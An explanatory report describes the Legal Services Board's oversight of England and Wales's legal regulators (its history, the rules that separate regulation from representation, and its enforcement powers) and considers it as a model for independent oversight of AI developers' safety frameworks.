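# The Legal Services Board as a model for overseeing AI developers' safety frameworks

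## What is the Legal Services Board, and what are AI developers' safety frameworks?

The Legal Services Board (LSB) is a public body that oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales. These regulators license and discipline individual lawyers, such as solicitors and barristers. The LSB approves the regulators' rules, assesses their performance and can act against them when they fail. A body with this role is usually called an oversight regulator.

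A safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI systems sets out which capabilities it would regard as dangerous, how it will test for them and what precautions it will take if it finds them. Like lawyers, these companies play a large part in writing the rules they work under, and somebody has to decide whether those rules are good enough. Parliament decided in 2007 that a new body, the Legal Services Board, would do this for lawyers, and a few writers on AI governance have since proposed a similar arrangement for AI developers.

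### A profession that regulates itself

Under professional self-regulation, a body made up of an occupation's members decides who may enter the occupation, writes the rules of conduct, checks that members follow them and punishes those who do not. The usual argument for this is that clients can rarely judge a lawyer's work, even afterwards, but other lawyers can. Lawyers also argue that they should not depend on the government for permission to practise, because they sometimes have to act against it.

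The bodies that regulate a profession often also represent its members' interests. In the early 2000s the Law Society (for solicitors), the Bar Council (for barristers) and three smaller bodies each did both jobs. The government asked Sir David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review the system. His *Review of the Regulatory Framework for Legal Services in England and Wales* (2004) argued that the two jobs conflict, because a regulator should test a change in the rules against the public interest, while a representative body should put its members first.

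In one of Clementi's examples, the Law Society's leaders restricted funding for handling complaints against solicitors in the mid-1990s. He found it hard to see this as anything but putting members' interests first. The Law Society and the Bar Council also both fought for higher legal aid fees, which is proper for a trade association but awkward for a body meant to protect the public. The Bar Council also resisted letting solicitors appear in the higher courts, where barristers had a monopoly. A profession may sincerely believe that admitting outsiders will harm the public, and it is entitled to say so. But a regulator has to judge whether that is true, and here the regulator was the Bar Council itself.

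Clementi also worried that even if every restrictive rule at the Bar served the public, outsiders had no good reason to trust that it did. Many high street solicitors also complained that the Law Society had done too little for them as their work opened up to competition. The governing councils were another problem. The Law Society's had 105 members, five of them non-lawyers, and the Bar Council had around 120, all lawyers. Each body changed its chair every year, which Clementi thought left chairs no time to see through a difficult reform, though enough to worry about damage during their term.

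### From the Office of Fair Trading to the 2007 Act

The pressure for change came first from competition policy. On 7 March 2001, the head of the Office of Fair Trading, then the UK's competition authority, published a report on the professions (Hansard, 2001). It recommended applying competition law to lawyers' professional rules and removing unjustified restrictions, including limits on partnerships between lawyers and members of other professions. Carstensen and Wotton's *Getting a head start?* noted that the Office promised further steps if it saw no progress within 12 months, and called this "a minimalist regulatory response".

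The UK government then held a consultation in 2002, and consumers said that they lacked confidence in self-regulation alone and that poor complaints handling had made matters worse. In July 2003 the government called the whole framework outdated and too complex, and appointed Clementi.

He found a clutter of overseers. The Master of the Rolls, a senior judge, supervised many of the Law Society's functions, a government department supervised much of the Bar Council's work, and the Archbishop of Canterbury was in effect responsible for notaries under a statute of 1533. In its explanatory notes to the *Legal Services Act 2007*, the Ministry of Justice (2007) counted eleven office-holders and bodies with some regulatory role, in addition to the professional bodies. They had no common set of objectives.

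Clementi put two designs out to consultation, with a variant on the second, and received 265 responses.

- **Model A** took every regulatory function away from the professional bodies and gave it to a single Legal Services Authority, which would deal directly with lawyers. The Financial Services Authority already regulated finance in this way.
- **Model B** left regulation with the professional bodies and placed a Legal Services Board above them.
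- **Model B+** did the same, but required each professional body to separate its regulatory work from its representative work.

He chose B+, though he saw considerable advantages in Model A. A single authority would be more clearly independent of the lawyers it regulated, apply one set of standards, have clear responsibilities, and be able to take on new kinds of service without Parliament having to create a new body each time. In favour of B+, he cited the claim that practitioners commit themselves more fully to rules made close to their own profession and are less inclined to treat them as obstacles. B+ also made the profession's independence from government easier to see, allowed different regulators to try different rules above a common minimum, and avoided a large, risky transfer of staff in which expertise might be lost. Cost did not decide the choice. Accountants estimated that setting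 standards, making rules and enforcing them would cost about £47 million a year under Model A and £50.5 million under B+, including about £4.5 million for the new Board.

Two of his remarks matter for anyone who wants to use the design elsewhere. He conceded that a person starting from scratch, without professional bodies with strong roots, might well prefer Model A. He also addressed the objection that B+ resembled the arrangement finance had just abandoned, in which a Securities and Investments Board oversaw some of the many front-line organisations. He replied that the big financial firms had no real history of self-regulation, and that a failure among lawyers does not threaten the stability of a whole system as a bank failure can. Both points are specific to lawyers, so neither supports using the design in an industry that has no established professional bodies or whose failures could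 spread.

The government adopted the plan in a White Paper in October 2005 and published a draft bill in May 2006. The Act received Royal Assent on 30 October 2007. According to Access to Law's guide to the *Legal Services Board*, the LSB became fully operational on 1 January 2010. The Act also moved consumer complaints to an independent ombudsman scheme and let lawyers and non-lawyers own legal businesses together. Clementi had wanted both changes in some form.

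Parliament departed from Clementi's proposals on one point, the source of the professional bodies' powers. He wanted the law to give all regulatory powers to the LSB, which would then delegate them to any professional body it judged competent. That would have made the source of authority clear, and he thought it would reduce the risk of deadlock. The *Legal Services Act 2007* instead designates the professional bodies itself and calls them approved regulators. Because an approved regulator gets its position from Parliament, the LSB cannot simply take it away. As a last resort, the LSB can recommend that the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for justice, cancel the designation.

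### Who does what

The resulting system has four levels. Parliament sets the aims and decides which legal work needs authorisation. The LSB oversees the approved regulators. The approved regulators, or separate bodies to which they hand the task, make and enforce the rules for practitioners. The practitioners then serve the public. The Legal Services Board's *Approved regulators* page gives the bodies on the third level:

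| Profession | Approved regulator | Who regulates day to day |
|---|---|---|
| Solicitors | Law Society | Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) |
| Barristers | Bar Council | Bar Standards Board |
| Chartered legal executives | Chartered Institute of Legal Executives | CILEx Regulation |
| Licensed conveyancers | Council for Licensed Conveyancers | The Council itself, which has no representative role |
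| Patent attorneys | Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys | Intellectual Property Regulation Board |
| Trade mark attorneys | Chartered Institute of Trade Mark Attorneys | Intellectual Property Regulation Board |
| Costs lawyers | Association of Costs Lawyers | Costs Lawyer Standards Board |
| Notaries | Master of the Faculties | The Master of the Faculties, who has no representative role |
| Chartered accountants doing probate work or administering oaths | Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales | The Institute's own regulatory board, under an independent chair |

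Patent and trade mark attorneys share a regulator, so the LSB oversees eight regulatory bodies. The number of lawyers each one regulates varies enormously. The LSB's *Who we are* lists 154,988 practising solicitors, 16,862 barristers and 689 costs lawyers in April 2022.

The system does not cover everything that a lawyer might do. It is built around six reserved legal activities, which only an authorised or exempt person may carry on:

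- exercising a right of audience, which means speaking for someone in court;
- conducting litigation, which means taking the formal steps in a case;
- reserved instrument activities, chiefly preparing the documents that transfer land;
- probate activities, which concern the papers needed to deal with a dead person's estate;
- notarial activities;
- administering oaths.

Doing any of these without entitlement is a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Most other legal work, including most legal advice, is open to anyone. Clementi had already noticed that a solicitor's regulator can hold them to its rules when they give advice, but no legal regulator can do the same for an unregulated adviser who gives identical advice. The boundaries of reserved work can also be unclear. After the *Mazur* court case left the profession confused about who may conduct litigation, the LSB began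 a review of the five other activities, as Legal Futures reported in *LSB launches review to avoid another Mazur crisis* (2026).

Parliament also gave the LSB and the approved regulators a shared list of aims, the regulatory objectives, against which the LSB judges a regulator's conduct. Clementi proposed six and the Act began with eight. A ninth, on preventing and detecting economic crime, came fully into force in March 2024, and some older descriptions still give the number as eight. The others are:

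- the public interest;
- the rule of law;
- access to justice;
- the interests of consumers;
- competition;
- an "independent, strong, diverse and effective legal profession";
- public understanding of legal rights and duties;
- adherence to the professional principles, which include integrity, proper standards of work, confidentiality and acting in the client's best interests.

The objectives were deliberately left unranked. Clementi thought the regulator should weigh them case by case. The list was disputed even before the Act was passed. The Bar Council complained that it left out the basic purpose of regulation, which was to ensure that lawyers were qualified and ethical. The Consumers' Association objected to the objective of a strong profession, arguing that a strong profession is "one that successfully exerts power and influence with decision-makers". Clementi kept that objective,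 partly because English lawyers win a lot of international work. The list leaves a great deal to the judgement of whoever applies it. For example, a tougher entry exam may both protect consumers and restrict competition, and the Act does not rank one above the other.

The Lord Chancellor appoints the LSB's chair and its seven to ten other ordinary members, after consulting the country's most senior judge. The Board itself chooses its chief executive. The chair and a majority of the Board must be lay people, meaning they have never been authorised to do reserved legal work. Members serve for up to five years, and the Lord Chancellor can reappoint them once. The current chair, Monisha Shah, took up a four-year term on 1 April 2026 after a parliamentary committee hearing, according to the government notice *Appointment as Chair of the Legal Services Board*.

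The legal profession funds the LSB through a levy on the approved regulators, which they recover through lawyers' practising fees. For 2026–27 the LSB set a budget of £5.8 million, a rise of 1.7%, which will add £1.79 to each authorised person's practising fee, as the New Law Journal reported in *Legal Services Board sets out plans for year* (2026). The Lord Chancellor must also agree to the budget, as the Legal Services Board noted in *Smarter, risk-based oversight to drive up regulators' performance*. The LSB has around 30 staff and describes itself as independent of both government and the profession. The lawyers who fund it do not choose its members, but a minister does, and also has a say over its budget.

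All of this could change. An independent review by Richard Lloyd, a former head of the consumer group Which?, concluded in July 2026 that the LSB had "lost its way". In November the government accepted all of Lloyd's recommendations and promised a comprehensive review of legal regulation, but it would not commit to a new framework by 2029, as Rose (2026) reported in *Mixed response to government review of legal services regulation*. Later that month the House of Commons justice committee suggested that a single regulator could make the system simpler, according to Rose's (2026) *Justice committee backs major legal regulation reform*. The Bar Council opposes merging the regulators. The choice Clementi made in 2004, between something like Model A and Model B+, is therefore open again.

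### Safety frameworks, and the question they share with lawyers' rules

Several leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Suppose a developer worries that a model might help people make biological weapons. Its framework would first set a capability threshold, the point at which the ability becomes dangerous. The threshold might be that the model gives substantial help to someone with only a basic degree in biology. The framework would then specify a test. Volunteers with that background might plan harmless laboratory tasks similar to those involved in making a weapon, some with the model and some without, and specialists would compare the results. If the model made a large difference, the framework would call for safeguards before release, such as filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security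 around the model's weights, the file of numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

In this example, a senior executive, advised by the company's own safety staff, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate. The company also chose the threshold, designed the test and read the results, and it can rewrite the framework next year. Some laws now require the largest developers to publish a framework, but developers still write their own.

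The SRA and other front-line bodies make the rules for lawyers, and the LSB, which has a lay majority and statutory objectives, must approve changes to them. The parallel with AI is loose. An individual solicitor does not write the SRA's rules, which apply to more than 150,000 people, whereas an AI developer writes a framework for itself alone, without a professional body acting as an intermediary.

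The LSB could not do the checking for AI companies, because its authority covers only the approved regulators and a few related bodies, all concerned with legal services in England and Wales. The AI plan it published in June 2026 is about the use of AI in legal services. *UK Legal Services Board unveils AI plan for 2026-27* (Dino, 2026) describes work with the front-line regulators on guidance and on sandboxes, in which firms try out new products under a regulator's supervision. The LSB also asked the government for several years of steady funding, because the regulators are short of money and specialists. In a related scheme, the AI Growth Lab, the LSB will help firms with questions about client confidentiality and data protection.

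The LSB has limited power over AI even within legal services. Research it published alongside the plan found that people expect a lawyer to oversee the legal information and advice AI gives them. But when a consumer tool works without a lawyer, the usual regulatory obligations do not apply, and standards written for such tools are "almost entirely absent", as Legal Futures reported in *LSB exposes "expectation-reality gap" with legal AI*. If a solicitor gives a tenant bad advice on a housing dispute, the tenant can complain to the Legal Ombudsman, even if the solicitor got the advice from a chatbot. The tenant may have no equivalent protection if they ask the chatbot directly.

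## How is a profession's regulator kept apart from the profession?

Parliament adopted Clementi's plan to separate regulation from representation without breaking up the professional bodies. The Law Society is still legally responsible for regulating solicitors and still campaigns on their behalf, but the LSB's rules require it to delegate day-to-day regulatory decisions to the SRA. Keeping the two bodies apart therefore depends on detailed rules about who makes each decision, who appoints the decision-makers, what information the bodies share and who controls the money. Parliament set the aims of these rules in the 2007 Act and left the LSB to write the rules themselves.

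### Sections 27 to 30 of the Act

Section 27 of the *Legal Services Act 2007* distinguishes an approved regulator's regulatory functions from its representative functions. Regulatory functions involve making, changing and applying its regulatory arrangements, such as its conduct rules. Representative functions involve representing or promoting the interests of the people it regulates. For example, deciding how much insurance solicitors must carry is regulatory, while campaigning against an increase is representative.

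Under section 28, an approved regulator must regulate in a way compatible with the regulatory objectives, so far as is reasonably practicable. It keeps this duty after delegating the work, so the Law Society has a legitimate reason to ask how well the SRA is regulating.

Section 29 prevents the LSB from overseeing the representative work of professional bodies. For example, the LSB cannot tell the Bar Council what to campaign for, but it can act if the campaigning starts to affect regulation.

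Section 30 requires the LSB to make "internal governance rules" with two aims. First, a professional body's representative functions must not prejudice the way it regulates. Second, the body must take regulatory decisions independently of representative ones "so far as reasonably practicable". Only the second aim has this qualification, which lets a body argue that a cleaner split would be impractical, perhaps because it has few staff. The LSB has tried to limit such arguments by taking the view that the test is what a reasonably informed onlooker would think, and that a body's own opinion of what is practicable is only a starting point.

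The rules must also require an approved regulator to take reasonable steps to provide the resources that regulation reasonably requires. The people who do the regulating must be able to deal directly with the LSB, the Legal Services Consumer Panel, other approved regulators and the Office for Legal Complaints, which runs the ombudsman scheme. They must also be able to tell the LSB if they think someone is harming their independence or effectiveness. If SRA staff believed that the Law Society was underfunding them, they could tell the LSB without asking the Law Society first.

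The Act does not let the LSB order a full structural or legal separation, although the LSB, the SRA and the Bar Standards Board all favour one, as Legal Futures' *LSB reveals "stream of disagreements" as it begins review of regulatory independence* noted. The LSB has also complained of "fundamental tensions in the Act". It can take enforcement action only against approved regulators, so the Law Society must answer for its separation from the SRA even though it is supposed to leave the SRA alone.

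### The internal governance rules

The LSB made its first rules in 2009, changed the parts on appointments and chairs in 2014, and replaced them in July 2019 with rules that are still in force. Before the 2019 rules, it had received notice of 30 disputes about independence in three years, mostly over governance, according to Legal Futures' *LSB reforms to end "different treatment" for accountants*. The Legal Services Board's *Proposed Internal Governance Rules* (2018) attributed many of these disputes to confusion about the parent body's remaining role once it had delegated.

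Under the new rules, the parent body keeps only a "residual role". It must hand almost all regulatory functions to a separate body and then satisfy itself that this body is meeting the section 28 duty. The LSB calls this checking "assurance" and uses "oversight" only for its own work. The parent may ask for the information it reasonably needs for assurance, but not for anything that might undermine the regulator's independence or effectiveness.

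The Legal Services Board's *Requirements and expectations under the IGR* (2024) bars the parent from using the regulator's answers to promote its members' interests, unless the information is public or the regulator also supplied it for that purpose. Suppose the SRA privately tells the Law Society that it might raise insurance requirements, so that the Law Society can check that the SRA is planning properly. The Law Society cannot use that briefing to start campaigning early.

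The regulator's board must have a lay chair and a lay majority. The Legal Services Board (LSB) introduced the lay chair requirement in February 2014 for new appointments at the largest regulators (LSB, *Lay chairs mandated by the LSB for regulatory bodies*, 2014). It also made the regulators responsible for appointing their own boards. The Bar Council and the legal executives' body already worked this way, so the change was aimed at the Law Society, according to Legal Futures' *Law Society loses control of SRA chair and board appointments*. Anyone involved in regulatory decisions must also stay out of representative work, a ban that the older rules applied only to board members.

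The LSB can give a body a written exemption from a rule. The Legal Services Board's *Independent regulation* page records that it exempted the patent and trade mark regulator from both the lay majority requirement and the ban on dual roles in 2020, and exempted the SRA, the largest regulator, from the lay majority requirement in August 2022.

The regulator draws up its own budget and decides how to spend it. It may share services such as computer systems or human resources with its parent only if both bodies agree that sharing will not infringe the separation, that the service will suit the regulator's work, and that sharing is necessary for efficiency and cost-effectiveness. The regulator must also get terms at least as good as the parent's.

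The LSB's 2018 draft would have barred the parent from influencing the regulator's strategy, appointments or budget, except by answering a consultation on the budget. After another consultation in May 2019, the LSB settled on a weaker rule. Legal Futures' *Cry freedom* explained that a parent may now try to influence all three as a representative of its members, but must not prejudice the regulator's judgement. For example, the Law Society can argue in public that the SRA spends too much, but it cannot withhold money until the SRA drops a project. A complete ban would have been hard to apply, because trying to influence the regulator is a large part of a representative body's job. But under the weaker rule, the LSB has to decide case by case when lobbying has become prejudice.

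Enforcement starts with the parent body, which must monitor its own compliance, record every breach and how it fixed it, and tell the LSB about any breach it cannot fix in a reasonable time. The LSB ruled out using third parties to get assurance about compliance. It checks independence in its regular performance assessments instead, and it can fine a body that breaks the rules. If the parent body and the regulator disagree, they must make all reasonable efforts to settle the matter themselves. If they fail, they must refer it to the LSB before either acts. The LSB does not have to answer, but any answer it gives is final.

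### Who approves the fees

Under section 51 of the Act, an approved regulator can charge lawyers an annual practising fee only if the LSB has approved the amount, and can spend the money only on certain "permitted purposes", which include regulation, accreditation, education and training. The fee can also support the parent body. The 2011–12 breakdowns on the LSB's *Section 51* page list any representative costs alongside the costs of regulation and of the levy for the LSB and the Legal Ombudsman. To practise, a solicitor may therefore have to pay for some of the Law Society's work as well as the SRA's.

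The LSB's check on the practising fee is fairly light. It looks at whether the approved regulator has consulted widely, and it relies on transparency rather than detailed budget analysis to show that the fee is fair value. In 2021 it brought in rules that make regulators explain their spending more clearly, and the Law Society complained of "increased and disproportionate cost", as reported in Legal Futures' *New practising fee rules will allow "more meaningful debate"*.

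When the LSB proposed to end the parent body's power to approve the regulator's budget, it reasoned that the decision was the LSB's to make when it considered the fee. That protects the regulator from its parent body. But the LSB does not examine the budget in detail, so the main check on a wasteful regulator is complaints from the lawyers who pay for it.

### The disputes that tested the rules

The LSB's first formal investigation concerned the cab-rank rule, under which a barrister must accept any suitable case, much as a taxi must take the next passenger. The Bar Standards Board had applied to change the rule so that it would bind barristers only when a solicitor hired them on new standard contract terms or on other terms that the barrister agreed to. On 23 May 2013, the LSB's board decided to investigate the Bar Council's part in the application (Sheldon and Gillon, 2013, *Investigation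 progress*).

On 25 November, the LSB announced its finding that the Bar Council had not acted compatibly with "the principle of regulatory independence", and that this had harmed the public interest. Part of the problem was the rules the Bar Council had made for its list of defaulting solicitors. The Law Gazette reported that the LSB did not accept that these rules were representative work.

Legal Futures' *Papers reveal Bar intransigence over BSB independence row* reports that the Bar Council at first rejected the findings and that the LSB was about to censure it publicly. The Bar Council then accepted that it had broken the rules and offered four informal undertakings, which ended the investigation. One result was a protocol between the Bar Council and the Bar Standards Board, dated 20 December 2013, to protect the regulator's independence.

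In February 2017 the Legal Services Board (LSB) began investigating how the Law Society monitored the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). On 31 May 2018 it reported two breaches (Legal Services Board, *LSB finds that the Law Society broke internal governance rules*). The Law Society had created several monitoring bodies with overlapping and ambiguous remits, and its written regulations were incomplete and out of date. It had also failed to put the SRA in charge of the process of appointing SRA board members, which the LSB had required since 2014. The Law Society corrected this only in October 2017, after the investigation had begun.

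The LSB issued its first public censure. It found that the breaches could have impaired the SRA's independent performance of its work, but not that they had. The LSB's interim chair, Helen Phillips, went further in the same announcement, saying that the Law Society's actions had "impaired the effectiveness of the SRA". Both statements can be true if the monitoring wasted the SRA's time without changing its decisions.

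The Bar Council had interfered in a decision about a particular rule, but it had to give only undertakings once it backed down. The Law Society received the heavier sanction, although the LSB did not identify any decision that the Law Society had distorted. This suggests that the LSB treats bad arrangements as a serious breach in themselves. This is sensible because outsiders will rarely be able to prove that pressure from a parent body changed a particular decision.

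**CILEX, 2022–26.** In 2022 the Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX) approached the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) about replacing CILEx Regulation as its regulator. A public row followed, and CILEX and CILEx Regulation each referred disputes with the other to the LSB. On 4 October 2022 the LSB opened an investigation that covered delegation, money and the "apparent breakdown of relationship", according to its *Investigations* page. It issued its final report in April 2023. The LSB decided that CILEX had the power, in principle, to change its regulator, and took no enforcement action against either side, according to Legal Futures' *CILEX can press ahead with talking to SRA about switching regulator*.

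After a consultation, the SRA's board agreed on 25 June 2024 to take on regulating all CILEX members. Its chair, Anna Bradley, argued that most people find the existing set of regulators "bamboozling" and that a simpler system would benefit the public. The Law Society replied that solicitors and CILEX's own members objected, and that the Legal Services Consumer Panel thought nobody had made the case that consumers would benefit. Today's Conveyancer reported that the Law Society also insisted the SRA could not assume its consent, which was for the Law Society's Council to give or refuse. The LSB would also have had to approve the transfer.

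The transfer never happened. In early May 2026 the SRA published a draft business plan that dropped all further work on it, "given the need to focus on our current remit". The SRA's chief executive, Sarah Rapson, said "I can't rule it out forever", but it was not part of her plan, according to Legal Futures' *SRA and CILEX end talks on transferring regulation of legal executives*. CILEx Regulation remains the regulator, and its chair welcomed the news in the *Chairs Board update May 2026*. The LSB had decided only that CILEX had the power to seek a transfer, although some press reports say it had approved one.

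The CILEX case showed that a parent body can look for a different regulator even if it cannot tell its current one what to decide, and the rules on boards and budgets do not address this. CILEX had a respectable reason, since a single regulator for solicitors and legal executives might well be simpler for clients. Another parent body might do the same because it found its regulator too strict, and the regulator would know this when it made its next difficult decision. The main safeguard is that the LSB must approve the change. The LSB planned an evaluation of the rules in 2024, partly because of issues that the CILEX investigation had raised, and the work was still on its list for 2025–26.

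### Independence from whom?

These rules mainly protect a regulator from the profession's representative body. They give it much less protection against pressure from the government and law firms.

The government has no direct part in choosing the SRA's board or setting its budget, which helps to keep front-line regulators independent of ministers. But the internal governance rules bind only approved regulators and the bodies to which they delegate, so they do not restrict ministers. Ministers can also influence the LSB, which oversees the front-line regulators, through their appointments to it and their say over its budget. Lloyd's *The Legal Services Board Independent Public Bodies Review* (2026) accepted that the LSB should take its day-to-day decisions "free from political interference", but Lloyd also wanted it to act in line with wider government priorities and wanted the Ministry of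 Justice to supervise it more actively. The Competition and Markets Authority took a stricter view in 2016, calling full independence from both government and legal businesses a fundamental principle.

Law firms can also press a regulator without going through a representative body. The internal governance rules do not cover a large firm that lobbies the SRA on its own account or offers jobs to SRA staff, because the Act defines representative functions as functions of the approved regulator. The LSB exempts the Council for Licensed Conveyancers from several of these rules because it has no representative role and so faces less risk to its independence. Yet conveyancing firms have as much reason as any others to want a lenient regulator. The lay majority and the regulatory objectives give some protection. Independence from the regulated firms themselves is the hardest kind to secure in AI,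 where safety committees often sit inside the companies whose products they assess.

Practitioners still pay for their own regulation. Because the fee is compulsory, a solicitor who dislikes an SRA decision cannot refuse to pay and keep practising, so the SRA is less exposed to pressure from those who fund it than an auditor whose client can hire someone else. But lawyers as a group have an interest in a cheap regulator as well as a lenient one, and the SRA must consult the people who will pay before every budget increase.

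## What can the Legal Services Board do when a regulator fails?

A regulator that is independent of its profession can still do its job badly, for example by inspecting too few firms or taking years to investigate complaints. Part 4 of the *Legal Services Act 2007* gives the LSB powers to deal with such failures, and they have changed little since they took effect in 2010. The Legal Services Board's *LSB intensifies action to improve SRA performance and protect consumers* still lists the same six enforcement measures: performance targets, directions, public censure, fines, taking over a regulator's functions and cancelling its designation. The LSB can also demand information at any time, and its routine work includes approving changes to the regulators' rules.

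### Approving changes to the rules

Under Schedule 4 to the Act, a change to a regulator's "regulatory arrangements" generally has no effect until the LSB approves it. The term covers conduct rules, entry requirements, insurance and much else. *LSB Rules and Guidance* sets out how a regulator applies for approval. In October 2026, for example, the LSB approved amended guidance that will let the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) impose unlimited fines for economic crime, according to Legal Futures' *Legal Services Board approves SRA approach to unlimited fine power* (2026). The SRA's *Solicitors Indemnity Fund Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2026) notes that the SRA also needs approval for its indemnity rules, which govern a fund that covers some claims against closed law firms.

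The LSB can refuse a change only on grounds listed in the Schedule, such as harm to the regulatory objectives or to the public interest. If none of the grounds applies, it must approve the change, even if it would have written a different rule. The approval power also covers only changes that a regulator proposes. If the SRA is content with a weak rule, the LSB has to use one of its enforcement powers to get it changed.

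### The test for enforcement

To use most of its enforcement powers, the LSB must be satisfied that something the regulator did, or failed to do, "has had, or is likely to have, an adverse impact" on at least one regulatory objective. A likely impact is enough, so the LSB can act before clients lose money. It must also be satisfied that its response is appropriate in all the circumstances, including the effect on the other objectives. For example, an order to inspect every law firm each year might protect clients, but the cost could drive small firms out of business and leave some people without a local solicitor.

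Section 49 also restrains the LSB, though less than a legal bar would. The LSB must publish a policy on how it will use its powers, and in writing it must have regard to the principle that it should act only if the regulator behaved unreasonably. This gives a regulator a good argument against intervention if it made a defensible decision that turned out badly.

The policy must also take account of the benefits of settling matters informally, and the LSB settles some that way. In 2025 the Bar Standards Board gave the LSB voluntary undertakings about performance targets and a reform programme, according to the enforcement history on the LSB's *Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA)* page. An undertaking is quicker than formal action, but the regulator has to agree to it.

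### Demanding information

The LSB can use section 55 to demand information or documents from a regulator without showing that anything has gone wrong. It sends the regulator a notice specifying what it wants and the deadline. It can also require someone from the regulator to explain the material in person. If the regulator refuses, the LSB can ask the High Court for an order. On 6 May, the Legal Services Board (2026) announced that it would use this power to find out how the SRA was managing higher-risk law firms.

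Section 55 applies only to current and former approved regulators, so if the SRA has never asked a law firm for its accounts, the LSB cannot use the section to get them from the firm. The LSB's knowledge of law firms therefore depends heavily on what the SRA has already collected, and a regulator that supervises badly will probably have collected too little.

### Performance targets

Under section 31, the LSB can set a target itself or direct the regulator to set one. It must first send a notice that explains the problem and allows at least 28 days for a reply, and it must consider the reply before it acts. It must also publish any target it sets.

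In March 2026 the LSB directed the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) to write its own targets. The SRA says it worked closely with the LSB to choose them (*Performance targets for improvements published*, 2026). One target is to raise a performance indicator to 60%, then 70%, then 80% over three reporting periods. The SRA said this improvement depended on "manageable volumes of reports of misconduct" (SRA, 2026).

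That caveat is consistent with the Act, which only requires a regulator to "seek to meet" a target. The LSB cannot fine a regulator just for missing one. A missed target is useful mainly as evidence that the LSB needs to take stronger action.

### Directions

A direction under section 32 is a binding order to take or refrain from certain steps. The LSB can give one if a regulator has harmed the regulatory objectives, is likely to harm them, or has broken a legal requirement. It can also give one if a professional body has failed to keep its regulatory work separate from its representative work. A direction can require a regulator to start changing its own rules, so the LSB can use one to address a weak rule that the regulator would prefer to keep.

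The procedure is slow. In the case of the SRA's directions of May 2025, which followed the collapse of the law firm Axiom Ince, it took six months:

- On 29 November 2024, the LSB issued a warning notice with draft directions.
- Between 19 February and 26 March 2025, four statutory consultees gave their advice: the Competition and Markets Authority, the Legal Services Consumer Panel, the Lord Chancellor and the Lady Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary.
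- On 14 April, the LSB sent the Law Society and the SRA a revised draft, and both replied in May.
- On 27 May, the LSB gave the directions.

The SRA then had 12 months to comply, during which it had to report progress every three months and commission an independent audit. Before the warning notice, the LSB had spent most of 2024 on an independent review of what had gone wrong.

Consultation also changed the content of the directions. Legal Futures' *LSB lays out actions for SRA to avoid another Axiom Ince* reports that the consultees all supported formal action and that the LSB made the draft more specific in response to their comments. The LSB also dropped a reference to changing the SRA's culture and behaviour, because it could not measure this in the time allowed. The final directions dealt largely with things an auditor can check, such as reports to the board, records of decisions and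 procedures for scrutinising law firm mergers. A regulator could put all of these in place and still be slow to suspect a dishonest solicitor.

If a regulator does not comply, the LSB can apply to the High Court, which can order the regulator to take whatever steps the court thinks necessary. The LSB can also fine the regulator.

Under the Act, a direction can require only steps that the regulator already has the power to take, so the LSB cannot use one to give a regulator new powers. The SRA, for example, needed legislation to gain the power to impose larger fines on traditional law firms.

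A direction also cannot concern a specific disciplinary case or other regulatory proceeding. The LSB could direct the SRA to speed up all its investigations into missing client money, but it could not order the SRA to prosecute a particular solicitor or to drop a case. This protects lawyers from political pressure, since a minister might otherwise try to use the LSB against a solicitor who was suing the government. The drawback is that the LSB cannot intervene when a regulator is mishandling an urgent case. It can only require the regulator to handle cases of that kind better.

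### Public censure

Under section 35, the LSB can publish a statement criticising a regulator for an act or omission that meets the basic test. It must first show the regulator the proposed wording and allow at least 28 days for a response. If it then wants to change the wording, it must explain why and allow another 28 days.

A censure does not oblige the regulator to do anything. Nor can it make the regulator lose customers, because the practising fee is compulsory. It may still embarrass the regulator's leaders and give politicians and the press a reason to ask questions. The LSB can combine a censure with a binding measure, as in March 2026, when it censured the SRA and required it to set performance targets.

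### Fines

Section 37 allows the LSB to fine a regulator only for breaching the internal governance rules, the controls on practising fees, or a direction. It cannot fine a regulator just for regulating poorly. If the SRA misses warning signs at a law firm and clients lose their money, the LSB must first give the SRA a direction, and can impose a fine only if the SRA then fails to comply.

The LSB must publish a notice of the proposed fine and allow at least 21 days for a response. If the LSB then imposes the fine, the regulator has at least three months to pay and can ask to pay in instalments. The amount must reflect how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate or reckless. The regulator can appeal to the High Court on limited grounds, for example that the amount is unreasonable. The court can reduce or quash the fine but not increase it.

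The maximum fine is 5% of the regulator's income from its regulatory functions, taken from its latest audited accounts, under the Legal Services Board's *The Legal Services Act 2007 (Maximum Penalty for Approved Regulators) Rules 2009* (2009). According to the Legal Services Board's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2009), the LSB first proposed a cap of £250 for each person regulated, £5,000 for each firm regulated or £10 million, whichever was greatest. That would have allowed a fine of about £28 million for the Law Society and £10 million for the Bar Council, whose regulatory income was about £6 million. All but one of the 14 respondents to the proposal raised concerns. The 5% cap reduced the maximum fines to about £5.4 million for the Law Society and £300,000 for the Bar Council. The LSB also considered the cap of 10% of turnover used for utility companies, but thought it did not suit the scale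 of professional regulators.

### How much could the LSB fine over the SRA, and who would pay?

The SRA's income in the year to 31 October 2025 was £145.024 million (Solicitors Regulation Authority, 2026). Five per cent of that is £7.25 million.

This is an estimate, because it assumes that all of the SRA's income comes from regulatory functions. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Costs statement* (2026) shows that only £72.1 million came from practising fees. Another £45.3 million came from education and training, mostly exam fees, and £20.1 million came from the Compensation Fund, which pays the SRA for running it. If only practising fees counted, the cap would be £3.6 million. The fine would also formally fall on the Law Society, which is the approved regulator and includes the SRA in its accounts. Legal Futures reported that the SRA's draft budget for 2026–27 shows income of £195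 million, so the cap will probably rise. It would be £9.75 million if all of that income counted.

Clients lost about £100 million in the failures of two law firms, Axiom Ince and PM Law. The largest possible fine on the SRA, based on its latest accounts, is £7.25 million, or about 7% of that loss. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the money went missing from the law firms and the SRA's part was failing to stop this sooner. A fine is also meant to deter, and £7.25 million is close to a third of the SRA's £23.3 million reserves. The fine would go to the Consolidated Fund, the government's general account, rather than to the clients.

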